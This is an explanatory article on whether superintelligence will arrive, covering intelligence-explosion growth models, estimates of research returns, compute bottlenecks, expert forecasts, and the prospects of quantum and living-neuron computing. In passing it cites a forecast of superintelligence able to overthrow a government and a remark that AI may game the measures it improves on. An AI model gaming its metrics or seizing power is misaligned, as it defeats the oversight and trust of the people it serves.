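The estimate is 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. It assumes that AGI costs about as much to run as today's models. LEAP's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and at that price a company would get more research for its money by hiring people. But AGI might soon become cheaper, since the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling at least ninefold a year.

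### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Whether the improvements would keep coming faster is a harder question. Most researchers approach it with an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability.
- E is research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for their speed and skill.
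- λ (lambda) is the return on extra effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once software is twice as good, the same effort produces half the growth rate.
- c is a constant.

Suppose that AI now does all the research. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much effort, so E rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes (with a new constant):

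growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ ÷ β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

For a case that accelerates, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of the results for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, nine doublings take:

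4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Software is then about 500 times better, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

For a case that fades, take r = 0.83, which Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated from computer chess in 2024. If β is 1, λ is 0.83, and each doubling takes 2^0.17, or 1.125, times as long as the one before:

4.5 × (1.125⁹ − 1) ÷ (1.125 − 1) ≈ 68 months

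The same 500-fold improvement takes nearly six years, and by the end progress has slowed to about a third of its original speed.

The accelerating case can't continue for long. An endless series of doublings would take only about 19 months, after which software would be infinitely good. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down there, but it may fail much earlier, because the ninth doubling takes about two weeks and training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might keep up by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding algorithms that shorten training, but nobody knows how far either could go.

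The value of λ also looks high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, the explosion would still happen, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### Estimates of the ratio

When research effort and software quality have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. Comparing the logarithms gives:

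r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

At that value, doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing. Tadepalli compares this with several earlier results, including one from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper on the same feedback loop.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
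|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. It probably deserves the most weight, because today's leading systems are language models, but it may be too high. The data come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on those chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting people who had published in the field, which only roughly reflects the work done inside companies. However, most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could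 make them too low.

Tadepalli thinks a single ratio isn't enough. The usual equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can supply on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. For an explosion, the ratio for each must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the research as a whole, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

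Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure, because an explosion occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

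### Whether computing power would run out

AI researchers would need chips to run experiments as well as to think, but Tadepalli's model includes only the chips used for thinking. If 20 million AI researchers had to share today's supply, most might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to a software-only intelligence explosion.

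Ho and Whitfill show how large the effect could be. Suppose that research output (R) depends on chips for experiments (K) and research labour (L) like this:

R = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the labour raises output by only 26%. This divides r by three in the growth equation, lowering the estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, so progress fades in both.

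The formula assumes, however, that labour can make up for a shortage of chips to a fixed, partial degree. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure that degree in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour could easily replace chips. In the other, which accounts for experiments growing with the largest AI models, extra labour was worth almost nothing without extra chips. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem in the second model, because they improve experiments and full-scale training by the same proportion.

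So the dispute is largely about whether a small experiment can show what will work in a very large model. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small experiments, and AI researchers might become better at it. But some innovations show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with plenty of computing power but fairly small ones without it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some earlier analyses overlooked this problem but also underestimated how fast software was improving. These errors push in opposite directions, and Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear.

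There is a little evidence from inside Anthropic, where METR found that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If labour had risen 12-fold and chips had not, Ho and Whitfill's formula would give a 2.3-fold rise in research output (the cube root of 12). That is close to what METR found, but the match may well be a coincidence. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because it had changed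 its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

### The disagreement in late 2026

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises Erdil as giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, though Erdil said "10-20%". Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

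Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that the feedback loop would continue for many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data models need, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is well after Kokotajlo's, but Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and a colleague opened with a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades", which suggests an even later date.

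Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control, also thinks superintelligence could arrive very soon. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development.

Even a successful explosion in AI research might not carry over to other fields, as ASI requires. AI can practise coding millions of times because a computer can check the results in seconds, but a medical experiment may take years. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, responds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research is itself easy to check, for instance by measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He also argues that its discoveries tend to be general. For example,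 researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he quotes, replies that most of the work lies in finding a measure that AI can improve on without gaming it.

AI may also lack the judgement to run a research programme. *The five most important debates in AI right now*, by the journalists Timothy Lee and Derek Thompson, sets out both sides. In July, an international team found that AI agents couldn't tell when they had adequately solved a problem and were bad at abandoning unpromising approaches. Newer models gave similar results in September. Yet Anthropic found that, in cases where a researcher had made a mistake, Claude's ability to suggest a better direction had roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. Both findings could be right, because a model can improve quickly at choosing the next step and still be poor at managing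 a whole project.

LEAP's panel has forecast some measures of whether AI is speeding up AI research. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This matched the median forecast for 2030, though the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

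Their economic forecasts were also modest. The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $32 million per employee by the end of 2040, up from $14.2 million, or about 5% growth a year. The figure would probably rise much faster if AI replaced most of those companies' researchers. But because the forecast is only a median, someone could make it and still give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance.

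### How a deadline of 2100 changes the question

The second half of the sample claim requires superintelligence early enough to end disease and poverty by 2100, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. If ending them takes twenty years, superintelligence must arrive by 2080. AGI in 2050 would leave thirty years for the step to superintelligence, and even Erdil's median for full automation would leave forty.

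Here are the accelerating case, the chess case and the case in which a shortage of chips reduces r to 0.42. All three start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume that nobody adds any chips:

| r | Time to a 500-fold improvement | Improvement after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 17 months | As much as physical limits allow |
| 0.83 | Nearly 6 years | Over a millionfold |
| 0.42 | About 27 years | About 600-fold |

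Effective compute grew roughly a millionfold between 2020 and 2026, taking AI from GPT-3 to systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the chess case, better software alone would provide another gain of that size by 2080, even with progress slowing throughout. Nobody knows how large a gain ASI needs, but a millionfold gain might be enough. A 600-fold gain looks much less promising, since effective compute has recently grown that much in under three years.

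A fixed supply of chips is a reasonable assumption for an explosion that lasts months, but not for one or more generations. If companies keep adding chips at a steady rate, the number of AI researchers grows even without better software. In the chess case, software progress then stops slowing once it reaches:

growth of software = growth of chips × r ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 0.83, software improves nearly five times as fast as the supply of chips grows. If that supply grew by only 5% a year, software would still improve by about 24% a year.

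Progress must eventually run into physical and computational limits, and r will fall below 1 when that happens. The distance to those limits is one of the three main inputs in Forethought's model of how large an intelligence explosion could be. That distance makes little difference to most forecasts for 2029, but by 2100 even slow progress might have reached the limits. If the limits are only a little above human ability, ASI will never arrive, however high r is at the start.

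A deliberate slowdown would also affect the two dates differently. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown among the leading companies, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind support and President Trump opposes. A five-year pause would make the forecasts of ASI before 2029 wrong but take up only a sixth of the thirty years that the sample claim allows.

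## Testing claims about quantum computing

In the sample claim, the superintelligence of 2100 runs on quantum or biological computers. Three questions help to test any forecast that relies on a new computing substrate:

1. Does the forecast need it?
2. Which computation would it speed up?
3. How much faster would that computation be after overheads?

Superintelligence doesn't require quantum computers, because it could be achieved on silicon chips. Even if silicon chips run into energy limits, quantum computers would help only if they were better at running AI. That depends on how quantum computers work.

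### Qubits and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, but each run of a quantum computer returns only one result, as IBM (2026) explains in announcing its Nighthawk r3 processor. If the computer simply tried every answer at once, as popular articles often conclude it does, it would return a random one. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do that for only some problems.

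Heat and vibration easily disturb qubits. Error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit across many physical qubits, so that the computer can repair a fault without losing it. Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so this works only if the hardware makes few enough errors. On Helios, a 98-qubit machine made by the company Quantinuum, failures fell about 12-fold each time researchers moved to a larger version of the error-correcting code, according to UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record*.

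Each logical qubit requires many physical qubits. In 2024 Google thought it might need more than 1,000 physical qubits for one logical qubit that fails once in a million steps, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI* (2024). Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take 30,000 of its own physical qubits, or 900,000 of the superconducting kind that Google and IBM use, though its estimate for its rivals' hardware may be less reliable.

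Counts of logical qubits can mislead too. The company Infleqtion ran 30 of them on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the company's code only detects errors. A computer that detects an error but can't fix it usually has to throw away the run.

### Large speed-ups and small ones

Quantum computers are far faster than classical (ordinary, non-quantum) computers at a few problems. The number of steps Shor's algorithm needs to factor a d-digit number grows roughly as d³, while the work for the best known classical methods grows faster than any fixed power of d. Quantum computers can also achieve a similar gain in simulating molecules. Grover's algorithm searches N candidates with no useful structure in about √N steps, while a classical search takes about N/2 on average.

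Turning a trillion steps into a million sounds impressive, but quantum steps are slow. Suppose that a classical processor checks one candidate every nanosecond, that a quantum step takes 10 microseconds, which is 10,000 times longer, and that a million classical processors share the work:

classical time = N × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁶ = N × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds

quantum time = √N × 10⁻⁵ seconds

The two running times are equal when √N is 10¹⁰, so the quantum computer is faster only above about 10²⁰ candidates. At that size, either run takes 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. With 10¹⁸ candidates, the classical processors finish in 17 minutes and the quantum computer in nearly three hours.

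Adding classical processors raises the break-even point. With 100 million, it reaches 10²⁴ candidates, and a search of that size takes nearly four months. Adding quantum computers helps less, because splitting a Grover search among 100 machines makes it only ten times as fast.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made a more detailed comparison. They took a single classical chip, similar in size to Nvidia's A100, and a hypothetical quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond operations. A chip designed for the purpose could multiply 16-bit numbers 550 trillion times a second, and the quantum computer 10,500 times, about 52 billion times slower. If a classical computer needs Xᵏ checks where a quantum computer needs X, the quantum computer wins when:

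X > (52 billion)^(1/(k − 1))

Hoefler and colleagues allowed a run of a million seconds, or about 12 days, in which the quantum computer can do roughly 10 billion multiplications. Dividing that by the number of checks gives the amount of work that each check may involve:

| Speed-up | Checks needed to break even | Multiplications allowed per check |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2), as in Grover's algorithm | 52 billion | 0.2 |
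| Cubic (k = 3) | 230,000 | 45,800 |
| Quartic (k = 4) | 3,700 | 2.8 million |

With a quadratic speed-up, each check could involve only a fifth of one multiplication, which is too little for any useful calculation, let alone checking a candidate drug. Even this comparison favors the quantum computer, since a real competitor would have thousands of classical chips. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) reached much the same conclusion and found quartic speed-ups far more promising. Hoefler and colleagues therefore list many proposed uses as likely dead ends, including Grover-based drug design and many methods of training AI.

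By the same figures, an ordinary neural network would run far too slowly on a quantum computer. Cotra assumed that an AGI would perform about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience. At 10,500 operations a second, each of those seconds would take about 30,000 years to compute. Quantum AI therefore needs an algorithm that lets it learn or reason in vastly fewer steps.

### Quantum machine learning

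Researchers have looked for such algorithms for years. One obstacle is getting data into the machine. The hypothetical quantum computer above reads about one gigabit a second, so it would need over five days to read 60 terabytes of text. The classical chip, which reads 10,000 times faster, would need 48 seconds. Many quantum algorithms also have to read the data repeatedly. Engineers have proposed a quantum memory to hold the data, but Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) note in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the classical processors needed to run this memory could often solve the problem on their own.

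Training is also difficult. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its settings in whichever direction reduces its errors. In many quantum circuits, the difference between a better and a worse direction shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, so finding the right direction takes an exponential number of measurements. Researchers call this problem a "barren plateau". In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023), Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues examined common designs that avoid it. Many were simple enough for a classical computer to simulate, given data collected beforehand from a quantum device. They surveyed the designs case by case, so there could still be exceptions.

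Some supposed exponential gains have disappeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential advantage. The quantum algorithm relied on storing customers' preferences in a special data structure. Tang showed that a classical computer with the same structure could quickly pick out a small random sample, weighted towards the strongest preferences, and use it to make good recommendations. Other researchers have since done the same for many more quantum algorithms. A fair comparison of quantum and classical algorithms therefore has to give both the same access to the data.

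The claim of a quantum advantage in factoring looks much safer, because people have tried for decades to find a fast classical method and failed. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) treats that failure as part of the evidence for the advantage of Shor's algorithm. AI can now solve famous open problems in mathematics, so it may find classical shortcuts that people missed, as well as new quantum algorithms.

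Some researchers still expect an advantage in machine learning. Zhao and colleagues look for it in memory instead of speed. Their algorithm reads each piece of data once, adjusts the qubits' state accordingly, and discards the data. They proved that for certain kinds of classification, a classical computer needs exponentially more memory to do what a small quantum computer can. In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in cells, the algorithm used fewer than 60 logical qubits to match classical methods that stored 10,000 to a million times as many numbers.

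The proof is impressive, but even the larger ratio means at most about 60 million numbers, or around 240 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. The advantage would matter for data too large to store anywhere. The tasks in the simulations, such as deciding whether a review is positive, are also much simpler than training a leading AI model.

Another reply is that quantum computers could learn from quantum data, such as the output of physics experiments, without turning it into ordinary numbers. Google Quantum AI's *Roadmap to a large error-corrected quantum computer* lists quantum machine learning among the exponential speed-ups, "esp. with quantum data". This seems plausible, but most of the information an AI system needs about the world, from medical records to contracts, isn't quantum data.

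Reported speed-ups are not always measured against classical computers. In its Nighthawk announcement, IBM says the energy company E.ON achieved a 15-fold speed-up in quantum machine learning for power grids. The comparison was with an older IBM quantum processor, so it doesn't show that the new one beats a classical computer.

### Simulating molecules and materials

Chemistry suits quantum computers better. A molecule takes little data to describe, but its electrons can arrange themselves in so many ways that an exact classical calculation soon becomes impossible as molecules get larger. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications. The usual task is to find a molecule's lowest energy, which helps to predict its structure and how fast it reacts. In *Unveiling our new Quantum AI campus*, Google hopes for results such as better batteries,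 targeted medicines and fertilisers that take less energy to make.

The fertiliser example has become a test case. Some bacteria use an enzyme to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and the reaction happens at a cluster of atoms in the enzyme called the FeMo-cofactor. For years, researchers measured progress in quantum algorithms by the size of the quantum computer an algorithm would need to calculate the energy of a standard model of this cluster. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) then did the calculation on classical computers in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*.

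They realised that the model has at least 78,750 competing states but that most are fairly simple. So they ranked candidates with hundreds of less demanding calculations and used their most accurate methods on the best ones. They put the uncertainty at about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemistry, whereas one earlier attempt had been off by an estimated 63. The best-known target for quantum chemistry therefore no longer requires a quantum computer. But the final figure relies on extrapolation, and the model describes the cluster only at rest, so chemists still don't fully understand how the enzyme works.

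Other molecules may be harder. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, expect an advantage in calculating lowest energies only where all of these conditions hold:

- The problem fits on hundreds to thousands of qubits.
- The computer can efficiently prepare a starting state close to the true answer.
- It can efficiently simulate how the system behaves.
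- No efficient classical method exists.

The second and fourth conditions are hard to meet together, because a molecule with an easy starting state is often easy for classical methods too. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) found no evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry in general. In simulation, Kammerlander and colleagues could identify only one type of problem, concerning how information spreads through a quantum system, for which researchers can reliably generate cases that are hard for classical computers. A 65-qubit experiment has shown an advantage on this type of problem, but nobody has yet matched it to a practical problem.

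Classical AI is also an alternative to quantum computers for this work. Kammerlander and colleagues include machine learning among the classical methods that have reached impressive accuracy in chemistry and materials. Protein folding is one of the problems that Grover's algorithm doesn't help with, but Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, an AI system that runs on ordinary chips, to predict proteins' shapes.

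AI and quantum computers could also work together. According to *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026), some quantum problems that are thought to be exponentially hard to simulate directly become easy for simple classical models once they are trained on some data. A quantum computer could produce a limited set of very accurate results, and a classical AI could learn from them to handle millions of similar cases. This is probably the most believable way quantum computing could contribute to the benefits in the sample claim. It would help researchers find candidate drugs, but it wouldn't shorten the clinical trials that Amodei counts among the bottlenecks.

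### The hardware in 2026 and the companies' roadmaps

Quantum hardware is improving quickly. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Helios had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip. IBM's current Nighthawk can accurately run more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits. With error correction, IBM has shown up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard" operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform*.

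Several companies have published dated targets for quantum computing, which are easier to check than most forecasts about AI. Google's targets appear in its roadmap and in a 2021 promise described in The Quantum Insider's *Google Promises ‘Useful, Error-Corrected’ Quantum Computer by End of Decade* (2021). IBM's appear in its roadmap and in The Quantum Insider's *IBM Offers Roadmap Toward Large-Scale, Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer*.

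| Target | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google: a logical qubit that lasts a million steps | "2025+" | Not met by Willow's published result, about one failure in 1,300 rounds |
| IBM: first examples of quantum advantage | 2026 | IBM says this is met |
| IBM: 7,500 operations on up to three linked 120-qubit modules | 2026 | Met for one module |
| IBM: Kookaburra, combining quantum memory and logic | 2026 | Unclear; IBM's November hardware announcement doesn't mention it |
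| Google: a useful error-corrected computer | 2029 | Not yet due |
| IBM: Starling, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Quantinuum: Apollo, a fully fault-tolerant computer | 2029 | Not yet due |

Google's roadmap also marks two milestones as complete, in 2019 and 2023. Those dates record when Google reached them, so they show progress but don't test its forecasting. The next milestone is dated "2025+", which sets no deadline for Google to miss.

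IBM's claim of quantum advantage may not last. Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, writes that quantum advantage is generally accepted as achieved, but only relative to today's classical methods. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier quantum calculation, of a model of magnetism, that beat brute-force classical methods but was later reproduced by cleverer classical ones. IBM has published its circuits and results so that others can try to reproduce the results classically.

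Its next big target is "industry impact" by 2028, provided that companies and researchers collaborate. The target has no stated measure, and a miss could be blamed on too little collaboration. Starling will be much easier to judge. Even if only one in a hundred of its 100 million operations is hard, IBM needs a 2,000-fold increase from 438 hard operations in about three years.

Even if IBM hits that target, it would still fall short of broad practical use, which *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates will take between a billion and a trillion operations. Blue Jay, which IBM plans to build after Starling, would just reach the bottom of that range.

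However, the estimated number of qubits required keeps falling. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists one estimate that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take about 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) puts the requirement at 22,593 qubits and just over three days. Part of the drop comes from assuming a different type of qubit that nobody has yet built at that scale, and some comes from better algorithms and error correction. Anyone who forecasts a date from a fixed number of qubits could therefore make the same mistake as Cotra, who underestimated how fast AI algorithms would improve.

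Joe Altepeter runs a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that evaluates quantum computer designs. Jacobs's *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* reports that, at a conference late that year, Altepeter thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an industrially useful quantum computer. His team had found huge obstacles for every design, but none that ruled out success. Ryan Babbush of Google, who spoke at the same conference, was more worried about a shortage of uses for the machines.

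### Judging the quantum part of the sample claim

"Running on quantum computers" could mean that quantum processors do most of the computing for the leading AI system. A chance of a few per cent by 2100 seems reasonable for that version, because it would require both better hardware and the discovery of a quantum algorithm that greatly speeds up general learning or reasoning. The chance shouldn't be zero, since 74 years is a long time and superintelligent researchers might find such an algorithm, though they would also be looking for better classical ones.

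A weaker version of the claim is that superintelligence will use quantum computers as scientific instruments. This is considerably more likely than not if superintelligence arrives and quantum hardware keeps improving. Forecasters who mean this should say so, because an AI that occasionally sends a chemistry problem to a quantum computer still runs on conventional chips.

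## Testing claims about biological computing

The sample claim would also come true if superintelligence ran on biological computers. People use that phrase for three technologies that have little in common:

- **Living neurons.** Researchers grow brain cells on a chip covered with electrodes, send electrical signals to the cells and treat their responses as the output.
- **DNA.** The order of the four chemical units in a strand can store data, and reactions between strands can perform calculations.
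- **Brain-inspired chips.** These silicon circuits, also called neuromorphic chips, imitate neurons by passing brief pulses to one another. Nothing in them is alive.

DNA is a better prospect for archives than for AI. Each unit of DNA can hold two bits and is so small that an enormous archive would fit in a test tube. But writing the data means making strands chemically, and reading it means sequencing them, which takes hours. A running AI model needs its data within a fraction of a second. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route through seven points on a map. The strands formed a huge number of possible routes at once, but the laboratory work took about a week, and the amount of DNA needed grows exponentially with the number of points.

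Brain-inspired chips could plausibly run AI. Hala Point, a system that Intel announced in 2024, imitates 1.15 billion neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. But it is made of silicon, so a superintelligence running on such chips would not make the biological part of the claim true, which leaves living neurons as the remaining candidate.

### The neurons that played Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones on a chip and connected them to the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. Their system, DishBrain, worked like this:

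1. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells. The place and frequency of the pulses showed where the ball was.
2. A computer measured the activity in other areas of the chip. Activity in some moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.
3. After a hit, the cells received a short, predictable pulse.
4. After a miss, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

The last two steps come from the free energy principle, a theory that implies neurons will change their activity to make their input more predictable. If so, they should learn to hit the ball, because that prevents the random stimulation.

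Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the other fifteen, over 399 sessions. Rallies became longer when living neurons controlled the paddle and received information about the ball, but not with an empty chip, random noise, or neurons that had no information about the ball. The human cells started worse than these controls and finished better, so part of their improvement only brought them level. In a second experiment, cultures that received no stimulation after a miss, or no feedback at all, did not improve significantly. The cells seemed to start learning from scratch in each new session.

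The dispute that followed was mostly about words. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists objected to the claim that the cells showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original study defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions". The claim is defensible under that definition, but much less interesting than most readers would have assumed.

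In a later experiment, described in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a lifeless, water-filled gel to Pong, and it improved too. Electric fields quickly move charged particles through the gel, and the particles drift back slowly, so earlier stimulation affects later responses. The gel's accuracy rose by at most about 10%, according to Popular Science's *A lifeless hydrogel blob can play Pong*. The result shows that a material can get better at Pong without anything most people would call intelligence, though it doesn't show that neurons and gel work in the same way.

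### From the laboratory to commercial machines

DishBrain used a flat layer of cells. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, instead proposed computing with organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Their organoids had fewer than 100,000 cells, and they hoped to reach 10 million. A human brain has at least 86 billion neurons, 8,600 times that target. The main obstacle to growth is that nutrients soak only about 0.3 millimetres into the tissue and cells further in die, so larger organoids will need artificial blood vessels.

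Two companies already sell access to living neurons. Researchers use FinalSpark's Neuroplatform over the internet. The company has four electrode arrays that can each hold four organoids, according to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026). Cortical Labs, where Kagan works, sells a machine called the CL1 for $35,000 (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026). The machine contains about 200,000 neurons and has around 40 customers, according to Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار*. In November 2026 the company linked 15 of these machines into a system called HIVE (Edwards, *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, 2026). Together they contain about three million neurons, or one for every 29,000 in a human brain.

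The most thorough test of the CL1 comes from Cortical Labs and Honda. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had 26 cultures steer a simulated creature around a six-by-six grid towards food. The cells received one of three signals, depending on the direction of the strongest smell, and could move the creature forward, turn it left or turn it right. Over 4,000 hours, the researchers tried 1,296 ways of delivering the signals and found 12 that produced consistent learning. With the best settings, the share of correct moves rose from 39% in the first round to 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers chose those settings because they scored well, so luck probably explains some of the rise, but the settings also worked in other cultures.

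The cultures scored 18–25% higher than a very small artificial neural network that had the same amount of practice, and the network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. This is evidence that neurons can learn from little data, but weaker evidence that they make useful computers. Each move and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 moves took 15 to 30 minutes, while a laptop could simulate four times as many in about a second. A simple rule of turning towards the smell would also have solved the task without any learning.

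Other recent results are similarly modest:

- In an experiment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, mouse organoids learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart. With feedback tailored to their performance, they did so proficiently in 46% of test cycles, more than ten times the rate without it. The improvement disappeared after about 45 minutes of inactivity, as Jacobs, in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem*, reports.
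- A CL1 played the shooting game *Doom* better than random firing would, but it still lost often, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*.
- At the University of Bristol, an algorithm identified Braille letters from the response of one organoid with 61% accuracy, and from three organoids with 83%. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* explains that the organoids themselves learned nothing. They turned touch signals into patterns of activity, and ordinary software learned to classify the patterns.

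Researchers call the Bristol arrangement reservoir computing. The learning takes place in the software, so headlines about "brain cells that can read" are misleading. Al Bayan reports that a team at the University of Nebraska used the same technique to train a CL1 to play *Mario Kart* in minutes instead of days.

### The energy argument

The usual reason for wanting biological computers is that the brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare it with a chip, one needs to know how much computation it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Cotra used, would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Nvidia rates its B200, a widely used AI chip, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and 1,000 watts. Dividing power by speed gives the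 energy for each operation:

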